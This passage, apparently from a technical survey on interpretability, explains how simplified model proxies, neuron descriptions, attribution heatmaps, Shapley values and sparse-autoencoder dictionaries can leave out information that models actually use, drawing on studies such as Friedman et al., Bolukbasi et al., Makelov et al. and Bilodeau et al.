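For their main experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next bracket in 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets of 20 types. After "( [ ] {", the only closing bracket allowed is "}", because the curly bracket is the most recent one still open. The *depth* at any point is the number of brackets still open. It is two in this example and never exceeded 10 in training.

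Each network had two layers, with one attention head per layer. Each head computes a *query* vector for the current token and a *key* vector for every token so far, each with 32 numbers. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds the results to get a score for that key's token. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and passes on information from each token in proportion to its weight.

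Friedman and colleagues first plotted these vectors in two dimensions, as many interpretability researchers would. The plots suggested that the first layer computes the depth at each position and the second layer uses it to find the most recent open bracket. Other researchers had designed a transformer by hand that solves the problem in much the same way, so this explanation was plausible.

They then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first keeps only the top singular components of the vectors, which are like principal components but computed without subtracting the mean. The second sorts the vectors into clusters and replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster. They computed the components and clusters from 1,000 training sentences. The third method, *one-hot attention*, needs no data. It gives the highest-scoring token a weight of 1 and every other token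 0.

Some test sentences repeated a pattern of opening and closing brackets from training and changed only the bracket types. On these, a proxy with four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the original model nearly 100% of the time. On sentences with new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the proxy's predictions differed considerably from it. A proxy made by clustering showed a similar gap. Anyone relying on either proxy would have underestimated how well the original model generalizes.

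One-hot attention erred in the other direction, doing slightly better than the original model on sentences nested more deeply than any in training, though it matched the original on new patterns. On the deeper sentences, the original predicted about 75% of closing brackets correctly, counting only those at least 10 positions after their opening brackets. It often gave the right bracket the highest attention weight but spread too much of the rest over other brackets. A diagram that drew only the strongest link from each token would therefore have made the model look more reliable than it was.

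Friedman and colleagues examined the proxies' errors to find out what the simplifications had removed. On new patterns, the proxies tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions too early. Matching brackets always have an even number of tokens between them, so it helps to know whether a depth is odd or even, and this distinction was prominent in the plots. The proxies kept it but lost some precision about the exact depth.

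An eight-dimensional proxy made the same kind of mistake as the original model at nesting depths up to 10, attending to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. But the proxy did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

### Which new inputs cause a gap?

Friedman and colleagues also trained somewhat larger networks, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and tested the networks on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. When the original network predicted a character correctly, the simplified version agreed with it more often on Java than on the other languages. This difference was statistically significant, although the test compared only three trained networks.

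The gaps were largest for words that had already appeared in the same function, such as variable names. When the researchers cut one head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on these words fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. The head appears to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and promotes whatever came next. It seems to rely more on the discarded dimensions when the language is unfamiliar.

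The gap was smaller for predicting spaces and Java's reserved words, perhaps because nearby characters are usually enough to predict them. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, possibly because human-written code contains other clues to the type of bracket.

Testing a simplification on a new kind of input doesn't always reveal what it has lost. In another test, networks translated commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. Longer commands caused a small gap between the simplified and original networks, but using the verb "jump" in new combinations caused none. Earlier work had found that networks that generalize well place "jump" close to the other verbs, so components fitted to the familiar verbs probably work for "jump" too.

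### How a faint feature can matter

The basic weakness of a simplified picture is that it can retain most of the variance and still omit information the model uses. The choice of data can add to this weakness. Suppose a layer produces two uncorrelated numbers that average zero. The first has a variance of 1. The second is 0 on 99% of the training inputs and +1 or −1 with equal probability on the rest, so its variance is 0.01. The model answers "yes" or "no" according to the sign of the second number when it isn't 0, and according to the first number otherwise.

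The first number alone explains 1/1.01, or 99%, of the variance. A proxy that keeps only this number is wrong on half of the 1% of training inputs where the second number is active, so it agrees with the model on 99.5% of the training inputs. On new inputs where the second number is active half the time, agreement drops to 75%, even though the model is the same.

Recomputing the components on the new inputs helps only if the second number varies enough. An analyst who keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance would now keep both numbers, since the first explains only 67%. But if the second number took the values ±0.1 instead of ±1, its variance on the new inputs would be 0.005, and the same rule would discard it again.

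Friedman and colleagues offer both explanations, that the data used to fit the simplification lacked the relevant inputs and that some important features are weak. They cite Lampinen and colleagues, who showed that a feature's strength in a network depends partly on how common it was in training and how hard it is to compute. They didn't test how much each explanation contributes, and neither accounts for one-hot attention, which isn't fitted to data and discards small attention weights rather than weak features.

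Neuroscientists have had similar trouble. Friedman and colleagues mention that early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so experiments with those stimuli could not have revealed what these neurons do.

### A neuron with three meanings

Researchers often describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it most, and these descriptions can also fail on new data. The BERT axis with three incompatible descriptions, mentioned earlier, is neuron 221 in the model's final layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) first looked at the sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora that activated it most, and these asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia described events and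 began with a date. Those from a collection of novels were about characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Across four datasets, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct themes each. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because each dataset occupies its own region of the latent space, so the sentences furthest along an axis come from a different region in each dataset. A UMAP plot showed the datasets as separate clusters, and, more convincingly, a linear classifier could tell them apart using the original 768 coordinates. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so sentences from the same part of the space tend to have something in common even if the axis itself has no meaning. People also readily see patterns, which probably contributes. One annotator found a theme in 56% of cases, while another found an average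 of 1.6 themes per case.

Some axes keep a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each axis into five steps and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent along it. Within any one dataset, 23 to 30% of word-axis pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four datasets. Chance would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset and in almost none across all four. So a few of the trends are general, but most hold only in the data where they were found.

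Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, attribute the conflicting descriptions to neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Each description of neuron 221 could then be correct but incomplete. Even so, a reader who has seen only the Quora sentences would make the wrong prediction about the novels.

### Choosing directions by their effect

If variance and top examples are poor guides, we can instead look for directions that change the output. *Distributed alignment search* trains a direction until interchange interventions along it change the output as a proposed account predicts. These interventions copy only an activation's position along that direction from one input to another. Makelov and colleagues argue that the copying can change the output as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use the direction.

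They illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three numbers (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and then outputs

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third number, h₃, carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

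We can instead copy along the diagonal v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations lie at 1/√2 and 5/√2 along this direction, so the copying adds (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0) to the first one. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. The difference in h₁, which the output ignores, has changed h₂ to a value that no input produces. An analyst who saw only the outputs would think the diagonal was as good an explanation as h₃.

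A real MLP layer has plenty of room for this. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers but passes only 768 weighted sums of them to the rest of the model, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues gave this model unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. They studied how the model picks the correct name, "Mary", as the next word. Earlier work had shown that the model uses the order of the names to do this and that the MLP layer in question contributes very little.

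They trained one direction in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream, then copied the values along each direction from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. A value of 0% means no change, and a value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

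| Location | Along the trained direction | After removing the part that later components ignore | All activations at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction no longer seems to matter when one copies the whole layer, which makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Most of the direction's effect also comes from a part that cannot affect the output by itself. The residual-stream direction passes both checks, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as faithful and don't reject the method itself.

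### Is it an illusion?

Several developers of distributed alignment search disagree with this account. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these are ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many numbers. Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a useful direction may well include some of that variation.

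Wu and colleagues also argue that the check in the table's middle column can reject a correct explanation. In the toy network, the output depends only on what lies along its weights, (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃'s direction that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using that part alone, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ fails the check. Copying along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, though, and rescaling the part to that length brings the output back to 5. But the misleading diagonal then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues note that the network's division into used and unused directions is artificial, since rotating the three numbers can swap their roles.

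The dispute over GPT-2 is partly about measurement. Copying along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues found about 4% in their own experiment, compared with 70% for the residual stream, and concluded that the search had found nothing of interest in the MLP layer. They point out that a probability moving from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% reduction in preference on the other measure without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to such a task, so one that consistently removes half of the preference is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

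Both measurements suggest that the model doesn't normally store the order of the names in this MLP layer, whatever one calls the direction found there. Copying the entire layer gives the clearer evidence, because the result doesn't depend on how one divides up the direction.

Makelov and colleagues' second example is weaker. They trained directions that made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and again the effect vanished when they copied the whole layer. But Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only return the other sentence's answer. Makelov and colleagues had tested their experiment on names with new names and sentence templates.

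### Predictions for larger models

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were small and that they simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects. The same concern applies to the replacement models behind circuit diagrams.

A test on large language models gave a more encouraging result for directions chosen by their effect, though it addressed a different question. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct when the inputs changed. In one of their five tasks, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two limits, and an unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Earlier work had found directions that represent the intermediate steps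 of this comparison.

For each new question, Huang and colleagues copy the model's position along these directions into its runs on familiar questions that it answered correctly. If the model then gives the same answer it gave to the new question, they take this as a sign that it is still using the method that worked before and that its answer to the new question is probably right. They score predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Their best method improves this score by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods, which use the model's confidence or internal features chosen without regard to their causal role.

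The method needs a mechanism someone has already identified. It also keeps the full model running, so it doesn't show whether a large model reduced to a few dimensions would have the gaps that Friedman and colleagues found. The paper's results aren't entirely independent evidence in the dispute over distributed alignment search, because three of its authors also co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

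A model's internals can also help predict its behaviour without revealing the cause. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to recognise valid bracket sequences. A network could succeed on the training data either by checking the nesting or just by checking that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Test sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers but invalid nesting, showed which rule a network applied. Networks with attention heads that tracked nesting errors on familiar sequences usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones. But when Li and colleagues disabled these heads, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule.

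Some of the one-layer networks followed neither rule on the new sequences and accepted any that began with an opening bracket. They didn't do this on familiar sequences, where accepting all of these would have meant misjudging half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned this simpler rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, a proxy fitted to familiar inputs could match such a network perfectly on them and still lack the rule the network uses on new ones.

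## What does a heatmap of input importance leave out?

Another way to explain a model's answer is to identify which parts of the input it depended on. The usual display is a heatmap, which colours each pixel or word by a score called an attribution. Each part gets a single number, so the scores can't show how the parts work together. Software then rescales, trims and often enlarges the scores for display, and any of these steps can change how important each part looks.

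### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is a gradient. If S(x) is the score that an image classifier gives to a class such as "dog", the attribution of each pixel is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

or how fast S would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that these maps tend to be noisy. They can also miss an input that matters a great deal. Suppose S equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would bring S down to 0.

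*Integrated gradients* deals with this by comparing the input with a baseline x̄, which stands for an absent input and is often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the difference between S at the input and S at the baseline.

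*Grad-CAM* looks at a layer inside a convolutional network, a type of image model whose layers produce grids of numbers. Each grid records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. If Aᵏ is the k-th grid and αₖ is the average gradient of S over its cells, the heatmap is

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and v(T) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set T are present and something else replaces the rest. To score input i, add the d inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when i joins, and average over all d! possible orders:

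φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over the orders, and T contains the inputs that came before i. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that an exact calculation has to go through every subset of the inputs. An image divided into 49 regions has more than 560 trillion subsets, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the values.

### From scores to colours

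A negative score means the input counted against the answer. If the software takes absolute values, 0.3 and −0.3 get the same colour, and a reader can't tell evidence for "dog" from evidence against it. A scale with two colours, such as red for positive and blue for negative, shows the difference.

Dividing each map by its largest score also hides how large the scores were. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 then give the same picture as scores of 2 and 1, so a bright region may have mattered a lot or hardly at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) rescaled their maps to run from −1 to 1 and noted that this hides the fact that integrated gradients scores add up to a meaningful total.

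Extreme scores pose the same problem as the oversized first token in the plots of LLaMA-7B. If three pixels score 100, 5 and 1, a scale that runs to 100 makes the last two almost invisible, while capping the scale at 5 makes the first two look equal. Some methods remove the lowest scores instead. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) sets a chosen percentage of them to zero because they typically belong to irrelevant background. This gives a cleaner map, but if the model uses the background slightly, the map no longer shows it. In medical imaging, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that people often smooth or filter gradient maps to reduce visual noise.

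Integrated gradients multiplies by x − x̄, the difference between the input and the baseline, so a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, this includes every black pixel, even if the model recognises a handwritten 0 by its dark centre. *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* (2020) adds that different paths from the baseline to the input give different maps.

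### Forty-nine scores and 50,000 pixels

A Grad-CAM grid is usually much smaller than the image. If a 7 × 7 grid covers a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, each score covers 1,024 pixels. Software fills the gaps by interpolation, commonly using a weighted average of the nearest scores. The reader sees a smooth ramp between a cell that scores 0 and a neighbour that scores 1, though the method computed only the two values at its ends.

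Buono, Sheikholharam Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, examined this step using simple shapes and patterns whose correct maps were known. They found two kinds of error, which correspond to omission and invention in the first section. In a β-error, a region that mattered disappears from the enlarged map. In an α-error, the map highlights a region that didn't matter. In some of their examples, different shapes with different correct maps produced the same heatmap. The short workshop paper shows in pictures that these errors happen, but it doesn't measure how often. Buono and colleagues have also developed a rival enlargement method.

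Current work uses similarly coarse grids. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) enlarges 400 scores from a vision transformer to 320 × 320 pixels, or 256 pixels per score. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) examines a network that searches radio-telescope data for signs of alien technology. The signals are lines one or two frequency channels wide, but each cell in the last layer's 8 × 8 grid covers 32 channels. The author switched to an earlier layer, where each cell covers 16 channels and is still many times wider than the signal.

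The method of enlargement also matters. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020), replacing one interpolation method with another halved a measured difference between kinds of map, though the difference remained significant. *JAFAR* (2025) proposes a learned method that enlarges a model's features from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 before applying Grad-CAM. This method gives sharper maps with fewer visible artefacts, while two of the alternatives the paper tested failed to produce meaningful maps.

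But a sharper map isn't necessarily more faithful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, whose maps fitted tightly around the signer's fingers. With only the region highlighted by Grad-CAM++ as input, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97%, compared with 54% for the broader Grad-CAM region. Part of this gap may exist because Grad-CAM left more of the image visible. The study also deleted pixels in order of importance, which avoids that problem, and Grad-CAM again did better, apparently because the network used the whole hand.

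A common way to grade heatmaps is to check whether the bright area falls on the object in the picture. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses this test and finds that heatmaps do not consistently score better for larger models. But the test is based on the assumption that the model relies on the object, so an accurate heatmap of a model that relies on the background would score poorly.

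### Three models with the same bar chart

Even with perfect display choices, very different models can have identical importance scores. Suppose a model has two inputs, both set to 1, and a baseline of 0 for each. An AND rule outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR rule outputs 1 if at least one is. A third model outputs the average of the two inputs.

| Inputs present | AND | OR | Average |
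|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Under the AND rule, the first input adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Under the OR rule, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Both average to ½, and in the third model the input always adds ½. A bar chart of the scores has two equal bars in all three cases.

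A reader can't tell from this chart what happens if the first input drops to 0. The output falls to 0 under AND, stays at 1 under OR and falls to ½ for the average. The chart correctly shows that both inputs contributed equally, but it isn't sufficient, in the sense defined earlier, for a question about changing one of them.

### Measuring what the scores drop

In *Shapley Residuals* (2021), Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues proposed a way to measure this loss. They picture each combination of inputs as a corner of a cube, or of a square if there are only two inputs. Moving along an edge means adding one input. Let ∇ᵢv be the list of changes in the output along each edge where input i joins, with zeros for all other edges. The method then looks for a function vᵢ on the corners whose own changes, ∇vᵢ, match this list as closely as possible in squared error. The Shapley value of input i is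 the difference in vᵢ between the corner with all inputs and the corner with none. The *Shapley residual* is the part that doesn't match:

rᵢ = ∇ᵢv − ∇vᵢ

All the residuals are zero exactly when every input adds a fixed amount regardless of which others are present, as is true of the average. For AND, the first input's residual is ¼ or −¼ on each of the four edges. OR has the same residual with all signs reversed, so both have length ½. The full residual therefore distinguishes all three models, but its length doesn't distinguish AND from OR.

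Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the loss would matter a great deal. An invented admissions system scores applicants by

f = g + d − 2dg

where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. It admits anyone with a score above zero. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is unsuccessful, while a man applying to the same department scores 2 and gets in. Yet if both variables average zero among applicants, the Shapley value of her gender is exactly 0. Knowing only her gender raises the expected score by 1, but adding it once her department is known lowers the score by 1, and the two effects cancel.

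Something similar happened with real data, in a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. For one reading at ten o'clock, the light level raised the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 if the hour was known. These two effects average −0.04, so light looked unimportant, but its large residual showed that the average was misleading.

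Correlated inputs cause another difficulty because their scores depend on how the method fills in missing inputs. For the model x₁ + 3x₂, with both inputs at 1 and an average of zero for each, filling them in independently gives Shapley values of 1 and 3. If the method uses only values that typically occur together, a correlation of 0.9 changes the Shapley values to 1.9 and 2.1, although the model is the same. With this second method, the residuals grow with the correlation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

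Computing residuals requires the model's output for every combination of inputs. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 variables, too few to treat each pixel of an image as a variable. The researchers also hadn't tested whether people understand residuals or make better decisions with them.

### Does the map depend on the model?

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a heatmap would look different if the model had learned nothing. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either cumulatively from the output layer downwards or in one layer at a time with the others left intact, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.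 They ran these tests mainly on networks that classified photographs, handwritten digits or clothing.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but *guided backpropagation* failed. This variant of the gradient method sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in an image without using a model.

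For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several parts of the network had been randomised, and the maps' absolute scores also stayed similar. But when the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The outline persists because the method multiplies gradients by the input (minus the baseline), so even random gradients leave a recognisable picture.

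The tests became a standard check, but later work weakened some of the conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that when an image contains a single digit on a blank background, a map of any reasonable network should highlight the digit. They designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the relevant one for a trained network, so it passed. They don't dispute that a useful map must depend on the model, but suspect the test is too weak to choose between methods.

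*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports two further problems. First, the usual similarity measure gives the best score when the maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common, so a method that outputs random noise does extremely well. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If a pixel has no effect on the lower layers, it can't affect the network's output even after the upper layers are randomised, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after. When Binder and colleagues tested maps by blurring the regions marked as most important instead of randomising layers, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than gradients or integrated gradients did.

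Results still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a vision transformer and found that its built-in heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, which looks like a clear failure. But the top tenth of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would produce. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sums up the current view that an explanation method must pass these tests but may still be uninformative if it does.

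### When attributions can do no better than guessing

Binder and colleagues' results concern particular methods and tests, while *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

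Even with only one input, two models can have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a small change. Suppose the input x is 1 and the baseline is 0. The first model outputs x. The second outputs 3x up to x = ½ and 2 − x beyond that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A loan applicant who took a positive score to mean "more of this will help" would be wrong about the second model.

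The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a reader uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with some input. Call the lowest chance of a correct answer among the rising models the specificity, and the lowest chance among the falling ones the sensitivity. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves ½ for each, and no rule based on the attribution can improve on this trade-off. The same is true for other questions about the model's behavior near the input, such as whether it responds to that input at all.

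The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range the reader is asking about, which a black image normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with suitable straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and the usual methods give the right answer for them. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which are correct for very small changes but can fail for larger ones, or Grad-CAM, whose scores don't add up in the required way.

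The result concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. In almost every case, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods such as gradients did much better on some of the five tabular data sets, but no method did well on the three image data sets. The image experiments scored single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but these experiments don't show how well attributions work for regions in practice.

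### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and observing the model's output. For example, setting one input to 0 and running the model once is enough to tell whether AND, OR or averaging produced the two equal bars.

For continuous inputs, they analysed a test that tries n random values within a distance δ of the current one and reports a dependence if the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output can't change more than L times as fast as the input, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with a probability of at least

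1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the chance of detection after n runs is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels would require about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

Such a test needs a specific question, and a heatmap can help find one. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* erased the region that Grad-CAM had marked as important and checked whether the network's score dropped. It also made maps of the same data with and without an artificial signal and subtracted one map from the other to isolate the signal's effect.

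Erasing parts of an input may produce something unlike anything the model saw in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally requires a faithful attribution to predict the effects of changes to the input, and those changes must be of a kind the model was trained to handle. According to the paper, gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes rather than the removal of a word. Methods that blank out words fail the second unless training included blanked-out text. The objection matters less if the reader is asking about a realistic change, such as a higher income on a loan application.

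### Heatmaps of text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on both the prompt and the tokens already written. A heatmap that links the final answer directly to the prompt leaves out these intermediate steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead traces influence through the generated text back to the prompt. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method scored higher on faithfulness than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons on two question sets, by an average of 11%. The paper tests its own method, and its faithfulness measure relies on altering the prompt, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs also applies.

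These measures can also give a method a better score simply because the altered text keeps more of the original. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes this problem and proposes comparing methods only when they keep the same expected amount of the original text.

Attributions can also score a model's internal features instead of words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features of a language model with the effects of strengthening or weakening each feature. In the tests with a linear classifier, the scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effect and −0.054 with its direction. The correlation with direction was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the classifier's own weights reached 0.410. SHAP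 therefore gave some indication of which features mattered but didn't reliably show whether they pushed the output up or down.

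## How much of a model survives in a list of features or a circuit diagram?

The features in that last SHAP test came from a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry corresponds to one feature of the model, even where superposition makes the features overlap. A reader could then look at a short list of features instead of thousands of numbers, and a diagram could link features across layers to show how the model reached an answer. Both displays have an advantage over a heatmap because researchers can rebuild activations from them, put those activations back into the model and measure how much worse it performs.

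### The list and its two scores

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and a decoder turns the list into an estimate x̂ of the original activation:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of z is the strength of that direction in the activation. The function σ sets most entries to zero. In the *TopK* version, it keeps only the k largest positive entries. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use a version called JumpReLU, which zeroes every entry below a learned threshold. Training looks for the weights that minimise

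‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

where S(z) penalises long lists, for example by counting the entries that aren't zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. TopK can do without the second term because k already limits the length of the list.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries of 3,072 directions on a middle layer of GPT-2, where each token's activation contains 768 numbers. They represented each token with at most 64 named directions and their strengths in place of those 768 numbers.

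Researchers usually measure what this loses in two ways. The first is the fraction of variance explained, calculated from x and x̂ as for a PCA plot. The second is how much the model's loss rises when x̂ replaces x. The loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In GPT-2, the replacement raised the loss from 3.96 to 4.04, which is equivalent to giving every correct token about 8% less probability.

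Many papers convert the damage into a percentage called *loss recovered*:

1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) / (loss without the activation − original loss)

The result depends on what "without the activation" means. Suppose the original loss is 3 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.1. If replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 13, the dictionary recovers 99% of the loss. If replacing it with the average activation raises the loss only to 5, the same dictionary recovers 95%. Shi and colleagues warn that published scores aren't comparable because they don't all use the same baseline.

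Neither measure shows whether the dictionary contains the model's own features. In a test described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance, yet only three of the directions had a close match in them. The variance score did not reveal this failure. The failure isn't universal, since a TopK dictionary found 99.9% of the directions in a similar test.

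Board games allow a similar check on a trained network, because the correct description of the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries on a model trained on chess moves. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 for how well single entries identified properties of the board. Linear probes scored 0.98 on the same activations, and dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised model scored 0.11. The dictionaries therefore captured something the model learned about chess, but much less than the activations contained.

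### Dark matter

Researchers call the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to rebuild *dark matter*. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of this error, x − x̂. One explanation is that the dictionary lacks entries for many features that lie along ordinary directions. For example, if it has no entry for French text, the French part of each activation stays in the error, and a linear function can predict that part.

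Even very large dictionaries can be incomplete. In a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but a dictionary with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them.

An error can be linearly predictable even when no features are missing. If a dictionary found every feature but made each one 10% too weak, x̂ would be 0.9x and the error would be 0.1x, which is perfectly predictable from x. O'Neill and colleagues note that dictionaries trained with a penalty on total feature strength tend to underestimate strengths.

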